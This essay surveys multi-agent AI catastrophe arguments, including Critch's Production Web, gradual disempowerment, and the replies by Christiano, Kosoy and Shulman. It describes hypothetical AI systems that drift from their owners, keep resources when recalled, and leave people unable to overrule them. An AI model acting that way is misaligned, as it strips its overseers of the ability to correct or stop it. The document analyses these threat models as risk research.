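Interacting programs have already contributed to serious damage outside the laboratory. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before, partly because of high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell much faster than people can. Hammond and colleagues report that later research found these programs did not cause the crash, but that experts widely agree they contributed to it by exploiting temporary market imbalances.

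Sensible instructions can cause a market crash through a feedback loop when many programs follow them at once. Suppose many investors tell their programs to sell whenever a share falls by 2%, to limit their losses. This rule protects an investor if she is the only one using it, but if thousands use it, the first sales push the price down further and trigger more sales. The investors then suffer the losses they were trying to avoid, even though every program followed its instructions.

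Feedback loops can also push prices up. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other until both were offering the same biology textbook for about $24 million. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 25% more. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so after ten rounds the book costs more than eight times its original price. Each seller's rule probably made sense as long as the other seller's price stayed fixed.

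A textbook that nobody buys does little harm, and the stock market recovered most of its losses from the flash crash the same afternoon. The crash is good evidence that the combined behaviour of programs can change too fast for their owners to manage. It is weaker evidence of permanent damage, because trading could be halted temporarily and people could wait for prices to recover.

### From laboratory games to extinction

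Hammond and colleagues conclude from the work on delegation games that capable, aligned agents with very similar goals "may end up producing arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". The mathematics supports this in a limited sense, because the theorem concerns the share of the available points that the principals lose, and those points can stand for anything. Losing 98% of them would not be a disaster if they stood for a five-dollar bet. Whether a real conflict between AI systems could threaten human survival depends on what the systems control, which the theorem does not cover.

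The experiments don't settle this either. Researchers choose the rules and payoffs, so a game can show how agents behave in a social dilemma but not how often they will face one. The agents can't take over machinery or shut out their operators, and the people running the simulation can stop it at any time. AI could cause extinction only if people couldn't stop it or didn't do so in time, and these games don't model either case.

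Hammond and colleagues describe a war game that comes closer to a catastrophe than anything else in this work. Language models controlled eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts at least some of the time, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. This is a good reason not to give such models command of an army. But no lives were at stake in the simulation, and a model might respond differently with real weapons and commanders involved.

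A simulation can also get the overall result right for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared groups of AI agents with groups of people playing the same repeated social dilemma. The AI groups could reproduce the people's overall pattern of cooperation, but individual agents responded to their neighbours differently than individual people did. The two kinds of group might therefore stop behaving alike if the stakes or rules changed.

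Another gap is that most of these games involve a handful of agents, while a company may soon have thousands of agents dealing with thousands from other companies. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have begun to study larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They point out that developers routinely test what individual models can do, but researchers have done much less work on what happens when many models act for different users.

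Extinction also differs from the boards' game in that it would kill the members of both boards. A loyal manager would never choose that to gain a few customers, which should make people more hopeful. The dilemma returns only if each decision adds a small risk. Suppose each of 100 companies gains 2 points by dropping a safety check, and each dropped check adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which every company would lose 1,000 points. Dropping its own check adds 1 point to a company's expected losses, less than the 2 points it gains, so a loyal manager drops it. When all 100 managers do the same, each company gains 2 points but has an expected loss of about 100. The argument depends on the size of the private gain and the added risk, and researchers can't measure either in a laboratory game.

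## Could AI cause human extinction with no single system to blame?

Several AI systems might together cause human extinction even if none of them would do so alone. Checking each system separately, for whether it could become unstoppable and whether it does what its owner wants, would miss such dangers. Critch and Krueger described two of them in 2020. Separate research groups might together create an unstoppable, or "prepotent", system that none of them intended, and automated companies might together form an economy that doesn't need people.

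### Uncoordinated development

Critch and Krueger classify the ways unsurvivable AI could come into use according to who built it. If one team did, they ask whether the team recognised the danger and whether it released the technology deliberately. If no single team was mainly responsible, they call the event uncoordinated development.

In their example, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages an online service for developing machine learning. The system lacks a key cognitive ability, so it isn't prepotent. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Group A could have tested its system thoroughly before release and correctly concluded that people could stop it, and Group B had no system to test.

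Critch and Krueger consider the combination relatively likely to be unsurvivable, because nobody tried to make it safe and humans can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. They call this the human fragility argument. They compare the Earth after such a change with an arbitrarily generated planet, where humans would probably die. The comparison may slightly overstate the danger from Group A's system, because engineers built it to do useful work for people and it might retain whatever training it had in avoiding harm. Critch and Krueger accept that safety work beforehand would lower the risk, but say nobody has a theory rigorous enough to show by how much.

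The two groups might carry on even if some members saw the danger, because each benefits from its own product. Countries keep emitting carbon for similar reasons. Critch and Krueger warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution", and they want trusted assessments of whether publicly available algorithms and hardware could become dangerous in combination. That would be a huge job, because a thousand published components can form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

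Single/single research would still help. If Group A's system stayed loyal, it might ask permission before giving itself a new ability. But Group A could answer sensibly only if it understood the ability, and the group has no control over who else uses Group B's algorithm.

### An economy that doesn't need people

The second danger begins with companies that run without human staff. Critch and Krueger imagine idealistic founders setting up such companies to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient. Similar companies then take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the others with raw materials.

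Critch and Krueger see a threat to human survival if some combination of these companies can sustain itself and grow without any human workers or customers. They don't see one in mass unemployment, or even in an economy where machines do most of the trading. Once companies no longer need people, people lose the leverage they had from being able to refuse to work for a company or buy from it. The machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent even if people could easily shut down any one company.

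By the human fragility argument, the economy's waste or use of resources would then probably endanger people. To prevent this, the leading companies would have to provide, or at least allow, welfare and environmental protection, even though people would have nothing to offer in return. Nobody would be responsible for making the companies do so, because nobody would have deployed the economy as a whole.

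### The Production Web

Critch turned this idea into a detailed story the next year, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The first version goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing firms use it to build management assistants, which study a company's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly.
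2. Companies that don't automate their decisions start to fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with one another and with new factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without input from outside companies.
4. One of these companies develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most companies in the web. The workers get generous retirement packages.
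5. The companies sell people a wealth of cheap goods. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit.
6. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
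7. People finally agree that the companies' activities threaten human survival. By then the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer need to appease anyone, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

By the last step, the web meets the 2020 definition of unsurvivable AI, although no person or company decided to deploy such a system. Critch doesn't say when people lose the ability to stop it. They could easily stop it in the early steps, but they have little reason to because goods are getting cheaper.

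Critch then rewrote the story three times, changing who does what.

| Version | Where automation starts | Why oversight fails | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies stop using banks, so regulators have nothing to audit | Years |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a | Years |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate and regulators demand reports, but countries relax their rules to attract the companies | Years |
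| 1d | Deal-making by programs that run as independent organisations | Governments are slow to oppose something that appears beneficial | Months |

Version 1c is the most informative because its institutions respond sensibly. Banks keep up, and governments ask companies to explain how their spending will benefit society. But countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries must relax their rules or lose influence. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find that a shutdown would take a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

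Version 1d is much faster. Five of the independent programs are at work by day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They win people over with free houses and food. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. If none shut down, one factory would lead to about 60 million in ten days.

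All four versions move from less automation to more, and from more human control to less, until no humans are left.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

The versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan.

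In the Production Web, the process is competition to produce more. Critch attributes its robustness to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does when a room gets too cold. A company that keeps its human managers and slows down loses business to faster companies, and the economy as a whole keeps automating. This happens whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate or go out of business.

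An inspector who looked only at individual systems could therefore have a dangerous one shut down and change very little, because a competitor would take over its customers. Critch thinks people could give every agent strong preferences against pushing humans aside, or they could reduce the competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He considers both approaches valuable and arguably necessary. He also points out that some robust agent-agnostic processes are good. He endorses one such process, a proposed market in which different solutions to regulating AI would compete, so that regulation could keep up with the technology.

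The four versions illustrate robustness but don't demonstrate it, because Critch chose how each would end. Real markets also eliminate inefficient companies more slowly than his do. Loyal customers, long contracts or a friendly regulator can keep such a company in business for years, which gives people more time to notice what is happening.

Critch also applies the idea to war. In his Flash War, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers have public instructions to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions and everyone dies. Single/single research could make such a malfunction less likely, and Critch agrees that this would help. But a false alarm is this dangerous only because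 each country relies on threats to deter the other, and a more reliable detector wouldn't change that.

### Are the companies simply misaligned?

The main objection is that the Production Web is a single/single failure. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied to Critch in 2021 that the management assistants in the story are not aligned with the goals of their users and owners. She agreed that several well-aligned systems could harm everyone by interacting badly, but did not think Critch had described such a case.

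Paul Christiano made the same point. Shareholders want to stay alive as well as receive dividends. He asked why each company would end up maximising production if every AI manager serves its shareholders, and at what point it would stop handing over the proceeds. He argued that an aligned manager would warn its board of a coming disaster. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them for its owners as it had to build factories.

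The story's wording supports them. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training on good business practice, which is a standard description of a system that has learned the wrong goal. When Christiano pointed this out, Critch said he would have called the companies "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to accept "misaligned".

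Critch replied mainly by describing how the companies get that way. At first, each AI manager checks in regularly with its board, which keeps it on course. The board then notices that these meetings slow the company down, and tells the manager to act without them. The manager may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. The manager has followed its instructions, but the company now serves its owners less well. Every board wishes the others would stop dropping the meetings, as in the game between two boards that each drop human review.

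Christiano disputed that such a manager is aligned. It keeps its owners satisfied from one decision to the next while moving ever further from what they really want, which he considered a textbook case of misalignment and exactly what alignment research is supposed to prevent. He seems right about the last steps of the story. Skipping meetings explains why a company makes choices its board dislikes, but not why it keeps its resources when the board asks for them back. An aligned manager could act quickly for a year and still stop when told to.

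Critch's reply covers the ending only if something other than disloyalty prevents the boards from calling their managers back. The most likely obstacle is that any company that paused would go bankrupt, so no board would give the order until the damage was done. In that case, competition between the boards would cause most of the harm, even if the managers were completely loyal.

### How much does it cost to look after people?

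Christiano also doubted that competition would be so harsh, because keeping people safe and comfortable should take only a tiny share of a very productive economy. In his example, the average investor saves 99% of her income, while another saves only 95% and spends the rest on things she cares about. He estimated that the second investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

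The loss may be even smaller. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, her wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and her share of the economy falls by only 31%. On these numbers, a company that looks after its owners doesn't get pushed out of business.

Critch agreed that preserving human values is only a small disadvantage in the long run, but he thought ignoring them might bring a larger advantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In the first, a group emerges that cares more about efficient business, and it makes that culture faster and more productive. The second culture feels threatened and encourages a similar group. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders, but the two groups have simple goals and easily make deals with each other. Eventually they overwhelm the cultures that produced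 them.

Christiano asked why these groups would cooperate so well. Suppose American and Chinese companies both make widgets. An American company that gave its trade secrets to a Chinese one would lose money and shrink, so competition should weed out such cooperation and favour companies that charge for their secrets, which is also what America would want them to do. Critch replied that even two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but he didn't explain why companies could strike such deals more easily than countries could. Without that explanation, his argument shows only that competition can wear away human values, not that this would happen quickly or go as far as extinction.

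The savings example applies only to an investor, who owns something that grows with the economy. A person who lives on wages and owns no shares has no such protection if machines take over her work. She isn't a principal of the companies in the web, so they can be perfectly aligned with their owners and still leave her with nothing.

### The arithmetic of near-perfect systems

Critch also replied that Christiano treated alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Critch regards it as a matter of degree, and thinks it is dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. In his example, multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost 0, while doing the same with 1 still gives 1.

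Suppose AI managers make a million important decisions, each with a 99.99% chance of being safe. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴,

which is zero for all practical purposes. To have even a 55% chance of a million safe decisions in a row, each one would have to be 99.99994% safe.

Some industries have reached that level of safety. According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. At that rate, there is about a 94% chance that a million flights will pass without a fatal accident. But it took 50 years for airline deaths per distance travelled to fall by a factor of about 100. Airlines could also learn from each crash, which isn't possible if the first serious AI failure kills everyone.

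The result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If the decisions come from identical copies of one model, and anything that makes one copy fail makes them all fail, there is a 99.99% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 1 in 10,000 chance that all one million decisions go wrong together. If the copies fall into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and each group fails as a whole but independently of the others, the chance of no failure is about 90%.

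The average number of failures is 100 in each case, so linking failures makes them rarer but larger. This reduces the risk if a single failure would be fatal, but increases it if society can cope with a hundred scattered mistakes and not with a million at once. Society can cope with most bad business decisions, so the 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of avoiding every one of them is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. A hundred small failures could also grow into a large one if one company's mistake causes its suppliers to make further mistakes, and testing each company separately wouldn't reveal this.

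Critch's arithmetic is a good reason not to assume that nearly aligned systems are safe in large numbers, but a weaker reason to move researchers away from single/single alignment. Improving the reliability of each decision from 99.99% to 99.99994% raises the chance of having no failures from almost zero to better than even, and single/single research alone could produce that improvement.

### Gradual disempowerment

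The Production Web is mostly about companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues extend the argument to governments and culture. They begin by arguing that large institutions serve people partly because people vote, boycott and go on strike, but more because institutions have always needed people to function.

Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas all work for their own benefit, and she can pay for it because her own work is useful to somebody. In the United States, household spending accounts for about 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of the economy's output has gone to paying workers. If AI did the work, money would by default stop flowing to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

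Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers know that a police force can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies with one funded by oil, which can be less attentive to its citizens. Harmful ideologies have also needed human followers so far, which limits the damage they can do before they run out, but AI systems could keep an ideology going without any human followers.

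These institutions may fail to keep each other in check because fixing one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford food again, but they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend their profits on lobbying for more of it.

Wages might not give much warning. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economists, wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. People could spend years getting richer and see little reason to worry. They may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers need AI sooner.

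Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy and have little say in how their country is run. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Extinction could follow if the economy stopped maintaining what people need to live.

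Most of the paper is about how people would lose influence, with much less on how that would lead to extinction. The step is plausible, since people who can't influence anything can't protect themselves. But a society could keep powerless people alive using few resources, as Christiano's figures suggest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the permanent disempowerment of survivors as a separate outcome from extinction. It adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, which is much harder to establish than the loss itself.

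Critch thinks extinction is a likely result. In 2021 he put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures losing control over AI this century by competing with each other, until humans died out. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050 in most of these cases. These are personal estimates of slightly different events, and he did not derive either from a model.

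### Replies to the argument

Supporters have mostly added detail about how the loss of influence would happen. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) starts from institutions that regard human judgement as a slow and expensive bottleneck. Each time they bypass it, people get less practice at using it. Eventually citizens can still vote, but nobody has the expertise to challenge a decision made by AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, predicts that workers will lose out first to other people who work with AI assistants, and only later to AI on its own. If so, some people's labour would still matter for a period after other people's had stopped mattering.

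*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts the argument and is more pessimistic about the outcome. Its author knows of no good solution and thinks people would be unlikely to survive for long once AI systems controlled most resources. Kulveit and colleagues also say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan", though they think it is currently possible to intervene. They propose measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it.

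The sociological assumptions have drawn the sharpest criticism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Workers who lose their jobs may organise, and voters may turn against automation well before it is complete. People also respond to what they expect AI to do, so they could push back before they lose control. Jedlička objects that the scenarios show a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which has seldom happened with earlier technologies.

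This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that countries which held back would fall behind. But they treat resistance mainly as something these pressures would overcome, and they don't estimate how strong it would be. Critch's version 1c has the same weakness, since Critch mentions people who want a shutdown only to say that they fail. Jedlička's criticism is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but not a reason to think the future is safe. Jedlička expects major social conflict, and a country in turmoil might automate its police and army sooner.

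Two other papers question whether competition and lost control matter as much as the argument assumes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control over the things people care about without controlling AI systems. Similarly, few airline passengers could fly the plane, but they still choose their destination. Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that airlines take passengers where they want to go because they depend on the fares.

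*The Veto Variable* (2026) derives the same final state without any competition. It considers a single AI system that aims to keep people well off but is hindered by their power to overrule it. Weakening that power hardly changes people's measured welfare, so the system does best by leaving them comfortable and unable to intervene. If this is right, researchers could discover gradual disempowerment through single/single analysis alone, provided they checked whether the principal can still overrule the system as well as whether she is happy.

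### Which steps need misaligned systems?

Kulveit and colleagues write that society could drift away from human interests "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". That condition is weaker than the one Christiano has in mind, because a system can follow its specification exactly and still fail its owner if she wrote the specification badly or her needs have changed. Whether disempowerment can happen without misaligned AI therefore depends on what "aligned" means. The table uses the stricter sense, in which each system serves its own principal's interests and stops when she tells it to.

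| Step | Could it happen if every system were aligned with its principal? |
|---|---|
| Companies hand management over to AI | Yes, because their owners profit |
| Workers lose their wages and bargaining power | Yes, because the workers are not the principals |
| Governments neglect their citizens | Yes, if the systems serve officials |
| Boards give up regular check-ins | Yes, if slower companies fail |
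| Owners cannot get their resources back | No, unless stopping would ruin them |
| The economy destroys what all humans need to live | Only if people fail to agree on limits in time |

The first four steps are enough to leave most people powerless, and some of those people could die if nobody chose to support them. No improvement in single/single alignment would prevent this, and better alignment might even speed it up, since owners would hand over more work to systems they could trust.

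Extinction is harder to reach, because it would kill the owners as well. It could happen either because the companies stop serving their owners, which is the failure that Kosoy and Christiano see in the Production Web, or because many loyal companies each do a little damage, like the 100 companies that each drop a safety check. The second route doesn't require any misaligned systems, but people would have to keep disagreeing about limits while their own survival was at stake, even though loyal AI systems might help them negotiate.

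Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that the Production Web story would no longer be very plausible if people fixed either of the two failures. Critch agreed, but he thought more researchers should work on cooperation, while Shah thought more should work on alignment.

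## If every system were aligned with its user, would existing institutions manage the rest?

Solving single/single alignment would not stop people from disagreeing. But people already settle many disagreements through firms, courts, markets and elections, and these institutions might keep working with help from aligned AI systems. Researchers could then concentrate on single/single alignment and leave the other cases to everyone else.

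Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2020 reply to Critch's essay on research areas. He expected society to approach multi/multi delegation in two ways by default. First, people could form firms and governments as they do now, and those organisations would use AI, since the methods that align a system with a person could also align it with an organisation. Second, AI systems representing individuals could join existing institutions, for example by trading in markets or taking part in democratic decisions.

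In the city full of competing scheduling programs, the council could use its own program to propose traffic rules and check that other programs follow them. Residents' programs could trade appointments or send the council their users' opinions of its plans. None of this needs a new theory of many humans and many systems, because the council already has a way to turn residents' disagreements into a decision.

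Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain. He wanted to know which of the biggest ones technical research could reduce.

Aligning AI with an organisation helps people only to the extent that the organisation serves them. For example, a program aligned with a local council does nothing for residents whom the council ignores. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that AI could weaken the pressure on governments to listen to people, if governments stop needing their work and taxes.

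### Asking loyal systems to design cooperative ones

In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy suggested that solving single/single alignment might also solve the problem of cooperation between systems. People whose systems were loyal but bad at cooperating could ask them to design better ones. Loyal systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others were doing the same. Kosoy thought the question needed more research.

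The game between two boards that must each decide whether to keep human review shows why a small chance could be enough. Suppose A's manager can inspect the code of B's manager, and reprograms itself to keep review only if it finds that B's manager will do the same. If B's manager has made the same change, both keep review and A's board gets 3 points instead of 2. If it hasn't, both drop review and A's board still gets 2, so the change never leaves A's board worse off.

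But this works only if the inspection is reliable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that B's manager has made the change, and A's manager mistakes an unchanged rival for a changed one 10% of the time. The change then gains a point in 5% of cases and loses one in the 9.5% where A's manager alone keeps review, so a loyal manager wouldn't make it. If the error rate is 1%, the losses fall to about 1% of cases and the change is worthwhile.

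Loyal systems might invent good methods of inspection, but users would also have to let competitors inspect their systems. The systems could also disagree about what to design. Two firms might both want a common rule for sharing road space, but each firm's system might propose a rule that favours its own firm. They would probably reach an agreement if any rule was better than none, but single/single alignment doesn't determine whose rule they would choose.

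Carl Shulman, who also criticised Critch's scenarios in 2021, thought aligned systems could do the technical work on cooperation once they were clever enough. That is easier to believe now that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. But Shulman expected the more important coordination problems to arise between the people developing AI, too early for those systems to solve them.

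### Systems that fit into society

Critch replied to Christiano that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency would not automatically make society healthier or more likely to survive, and might even hasten a destructive outcome.

Suppose a planning office receives 1,000 objections a year because writing one takes a resident a day. If an AI assistant can write a good objection in a minute, the office might receive 100,000. Every assistant does what its user wants, but the office can't read everything, and builders and residents wait years for a decision. The office could use AI to read the objections, as Christiano would expect. It would then have to decide how far the AI may judge them, and residents would want to know whether it was treating them fairly.

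Critch thinks engineers should align systems with the rest of society, meaning that the systems should fit into society as well as serve it. Besides the right goal, a system needs a transparent structure that lets outsiders see that the system is beneficial and fair. Otherwise, people will fight over what it is doing and whom it favours.

For example, two programs might have the same goal and divide water among farms in exactly the same way. One follows a published rule and keeps records that any farmer can check, while the other gives no explanation for its decisions. Under the second program, a farmer with a dry field may suspect that her neighbour is being favoured and start pumping water illegally, causing a feud that the first program would have avoided.

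In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, greater transparency could have shown what Claude would refuse, but it would not have settled who should decide this.

Critch recognised that a very well aligned system might make itself more transparent and fair, because its user benefits from living in a stable society. He preferred to build systems that way from the start, and thought this was necessary to bring existential risk below about 3% or 1%. He didn't show how he arrived at those figures, but there is a good reason not to rely on the system to change itself. A firm may gain from secrecy even if every firm would be better off with openness, and a system aligned with that firm would keep its secrets.

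Critch also worried that a society full of aligned systems would become too complex for people to follow, and too fast for them to monitor without what he called an "algorithmic government". Christiano replied that AI could help people understand and influence society, which seemed to him a single/single problem. An honest assistant could explain a great deal to its user, but her ability to change anything would depend on her power and on how much information other people's systems shared.

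### People without a capable system

AI representatives can protect people's interests in markets and democracies only if people have access to such representatives. Kosoy, commenting on Critch's essay, described an outcome in which researchers learn to align AI with individual users but not with society as a whole. A small part of the population then gains absolute power and abuses it, and factions may go to war. She thought the danger depended on how much more power people could get by spending more money on AI.

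| How AI power is distributed | What Kosoy expects | What she thinks people would need |
|---|---|---|
| One system is far more powerful than any other | Whoever controls it has all the power | A democratic design, or very secure rules for access |
| There are many powerful systems, but far fewer than people | Firms and governments use their capital to gain power until other people become irrelevant | Regulation that spreads access to AI |
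| People's own systems together match those of firms and governments | People can manage without systems that serve many users | Systems that are good at coordinating |

Christiano's AI representatives fit the last case best. In the other cases, a market would mostly reflect the wishes of those who could pay for the best systems. Kosoy compared laws that spread access to AI with the state's monopoly on violence, which also prevents strong individuals from dominating everyone else.

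Better negotiators don't necessarily help the people they negotiate with. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained language models of different sizes to act as sellers. With one training setting, buyers facing the two largest models lost 88% and 93% as much as the sellers gained, and the combined benefit to both sides did not change detectably. With larger adjustments to the models at each training step, buyers lost about half as much as the sellers gained, and the combined benefit rose. Training made the sellers better at serving their own side in every case, but a technical detail affected how much of their gain came at the buyers' expense.

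Christiano doubted that technical research on groups would prevent an elite from taking over. If one group became much more powerful than the rest, it would have little reason to use a method for sharing power, and making it do so would be a political problem.

### Technical and institutional remedies

Christiano's list of priorities included improving institutions in anticipation of AI and making AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society. He considered both very important but did not think computer scientists were the best people to do them. He also thought an AI system that combined everyone's preferences was unlikely to replace the state, and probably should not.

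Critch thought technical discoveries could change how people cooperate, and gave the example of smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically. In the discussion of Critch's essay, Sammy Martin suggested another use for technical work. Researchers might study AI agents in social dilemmas, find that the agents tend to coordinate in some damaging way, and identify a regulation that would prevent it.

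A regulator who looks only for an agreement between sellers could miss the pricing agents that kept prices high without exchanging messages. Researchers had to run the experiment to find out how such agents behave. Because these agents are already doing what their owners want, only a change in the market or its rules can protect customers. Similarly, an auditor can't enforce a transparency rule without tools for inspecting a model.

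New rules can also make matters worse. Daniel Filan warned Critch that established companies may influence regulators to be lenient with them and strict with newcomers, and that governments may regulate activities they don't understand. Still, he thought giving more people a say over AI companies would probably help with existential safety in particular, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may be less biased than a company's own staff about how dangerous its technology is.

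### Would there be time to bargain?

Shulman thought a few powerful countries could prevent the disasters in Critch's stories. In 2021 he noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion. He argued that loyal AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders that uncontrolled AI would kill them too, giving them a strong reason to make a deal and enforce it. He thought the leaders would be few enough to reach one and powerful enough to enforce it.

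Another participant in that discussion imagined military systems that were loyal but bad at bargaining. The systems persuade their leaders, in good faith, to let them make automatic threats, and then a crisis unfolds too quickly for anyone to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand over irreversible decisions to such incompetent systems, or that a powerful system would fail to foresee the danger. The reply was that leaders might trust a system with bargaining because it had done so well at other tasks.

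This disagreement is partly about how much warning people would get and how quickly institutions could respond. Leaders can respond to a clear danger, but Critch's stories involve many small losses of control, none alarming enough to make governments negotiate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

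Critch and Krueger had already set out three views on whether to prepare early. The optimistic view is that people would use treaties, laws and other non-technical means to prevent prepotent AI or keep it safe, so there would be no urgent need to study multi/multi delegation in advance. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in 1987 to stop the production of CFCs, only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. Another is the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy that agreed on the rules computers use to exchange data.

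Agreeing on internet standards was the easier of these two achievements. A computer that uses its own rules can't communicate with the rest, so everyone gains by following the common standard. The Montreal Protocol is better evidence, because a country could have let others give up CFCs while continuing to make its own. But the damage to the ozone layer was gradual, so governments could take 14 years to reach an agreement.

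The pessimistic view is that people would struggle to coordinate their use of powerful systems unless researchers had prepared technical solutions. Critch and Krueger mention the stock market's flash crash of 2010 and the First World War, in which commanders had weapons such as machine guns and mustard gas but had not adapted their tactics to them. The war is strong evidence that leaders can misjudge a new technology with disastrous results, but weaker evidence that preparation helps, since Europe's armies had spent years preparing for a war and had misunderstood what it would be like.

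Critch and Krueger also ask what would happen if, ten years from now, half of humanity could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but industries might pollute the environment before anyone could stop them, and some people might use their new abilities to seize power. The faster half could do 14 years of planning in about five days, leaving the slower half less than a week to respond, although factories and armies would still take time to build.

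Critch and Krueger don't predict which view is right. Their own view is precautionary, because a pessimistic forecast is most useful when it leads people to prevent what it predicts. They conclude, in what they call a value judgement, that researchers should think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world becomes so unstable that it needs the answers.

Preparing early is reasonable. If the optimists are right that existing institutions would manage, it wastes some researchers' time, but if they are wrong, a lack of preparation could be fatal. This argument doesn't establish how much effort to spend, and early research can focus on the wrong kind of system. Kosoy pointed out that progress on aligning AI with society might be impossible until work on aligning it with individual users had reached some milestone. That was a better reason to wait in 2020 than it is now,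 because researchers can now study real groups of capable AI agents.

### AI systems as mediators and negotiators

Christiano expected aligned AI to help people negotiate and draft agreements, and recent experiments support him for small disputes. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 people negotiate in pairs over a geography teacher's sale of a web domain to a small-business owner. In one group, after each pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed both people privately and proposed a new version, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both accepted 87% of the time. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people without this help.

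The timing of the interviews may help explain this. A buyer who urgently needs the domain for a product launch will hide her deadline until they agree on a price, because the seller could use it to charge more. After that, she can safely mention the deadline, and the seller can admit that he also wants to finish quickly. The new proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms.

Earlier software did much worse. Yang and Nyarko describe a study of 163 pairs whose deals could have been improved. Only 21 of them improved their deal after reopening it. That software made the pairs negotiate again, whereas GPT-4.1 wrote the new proposal itself.

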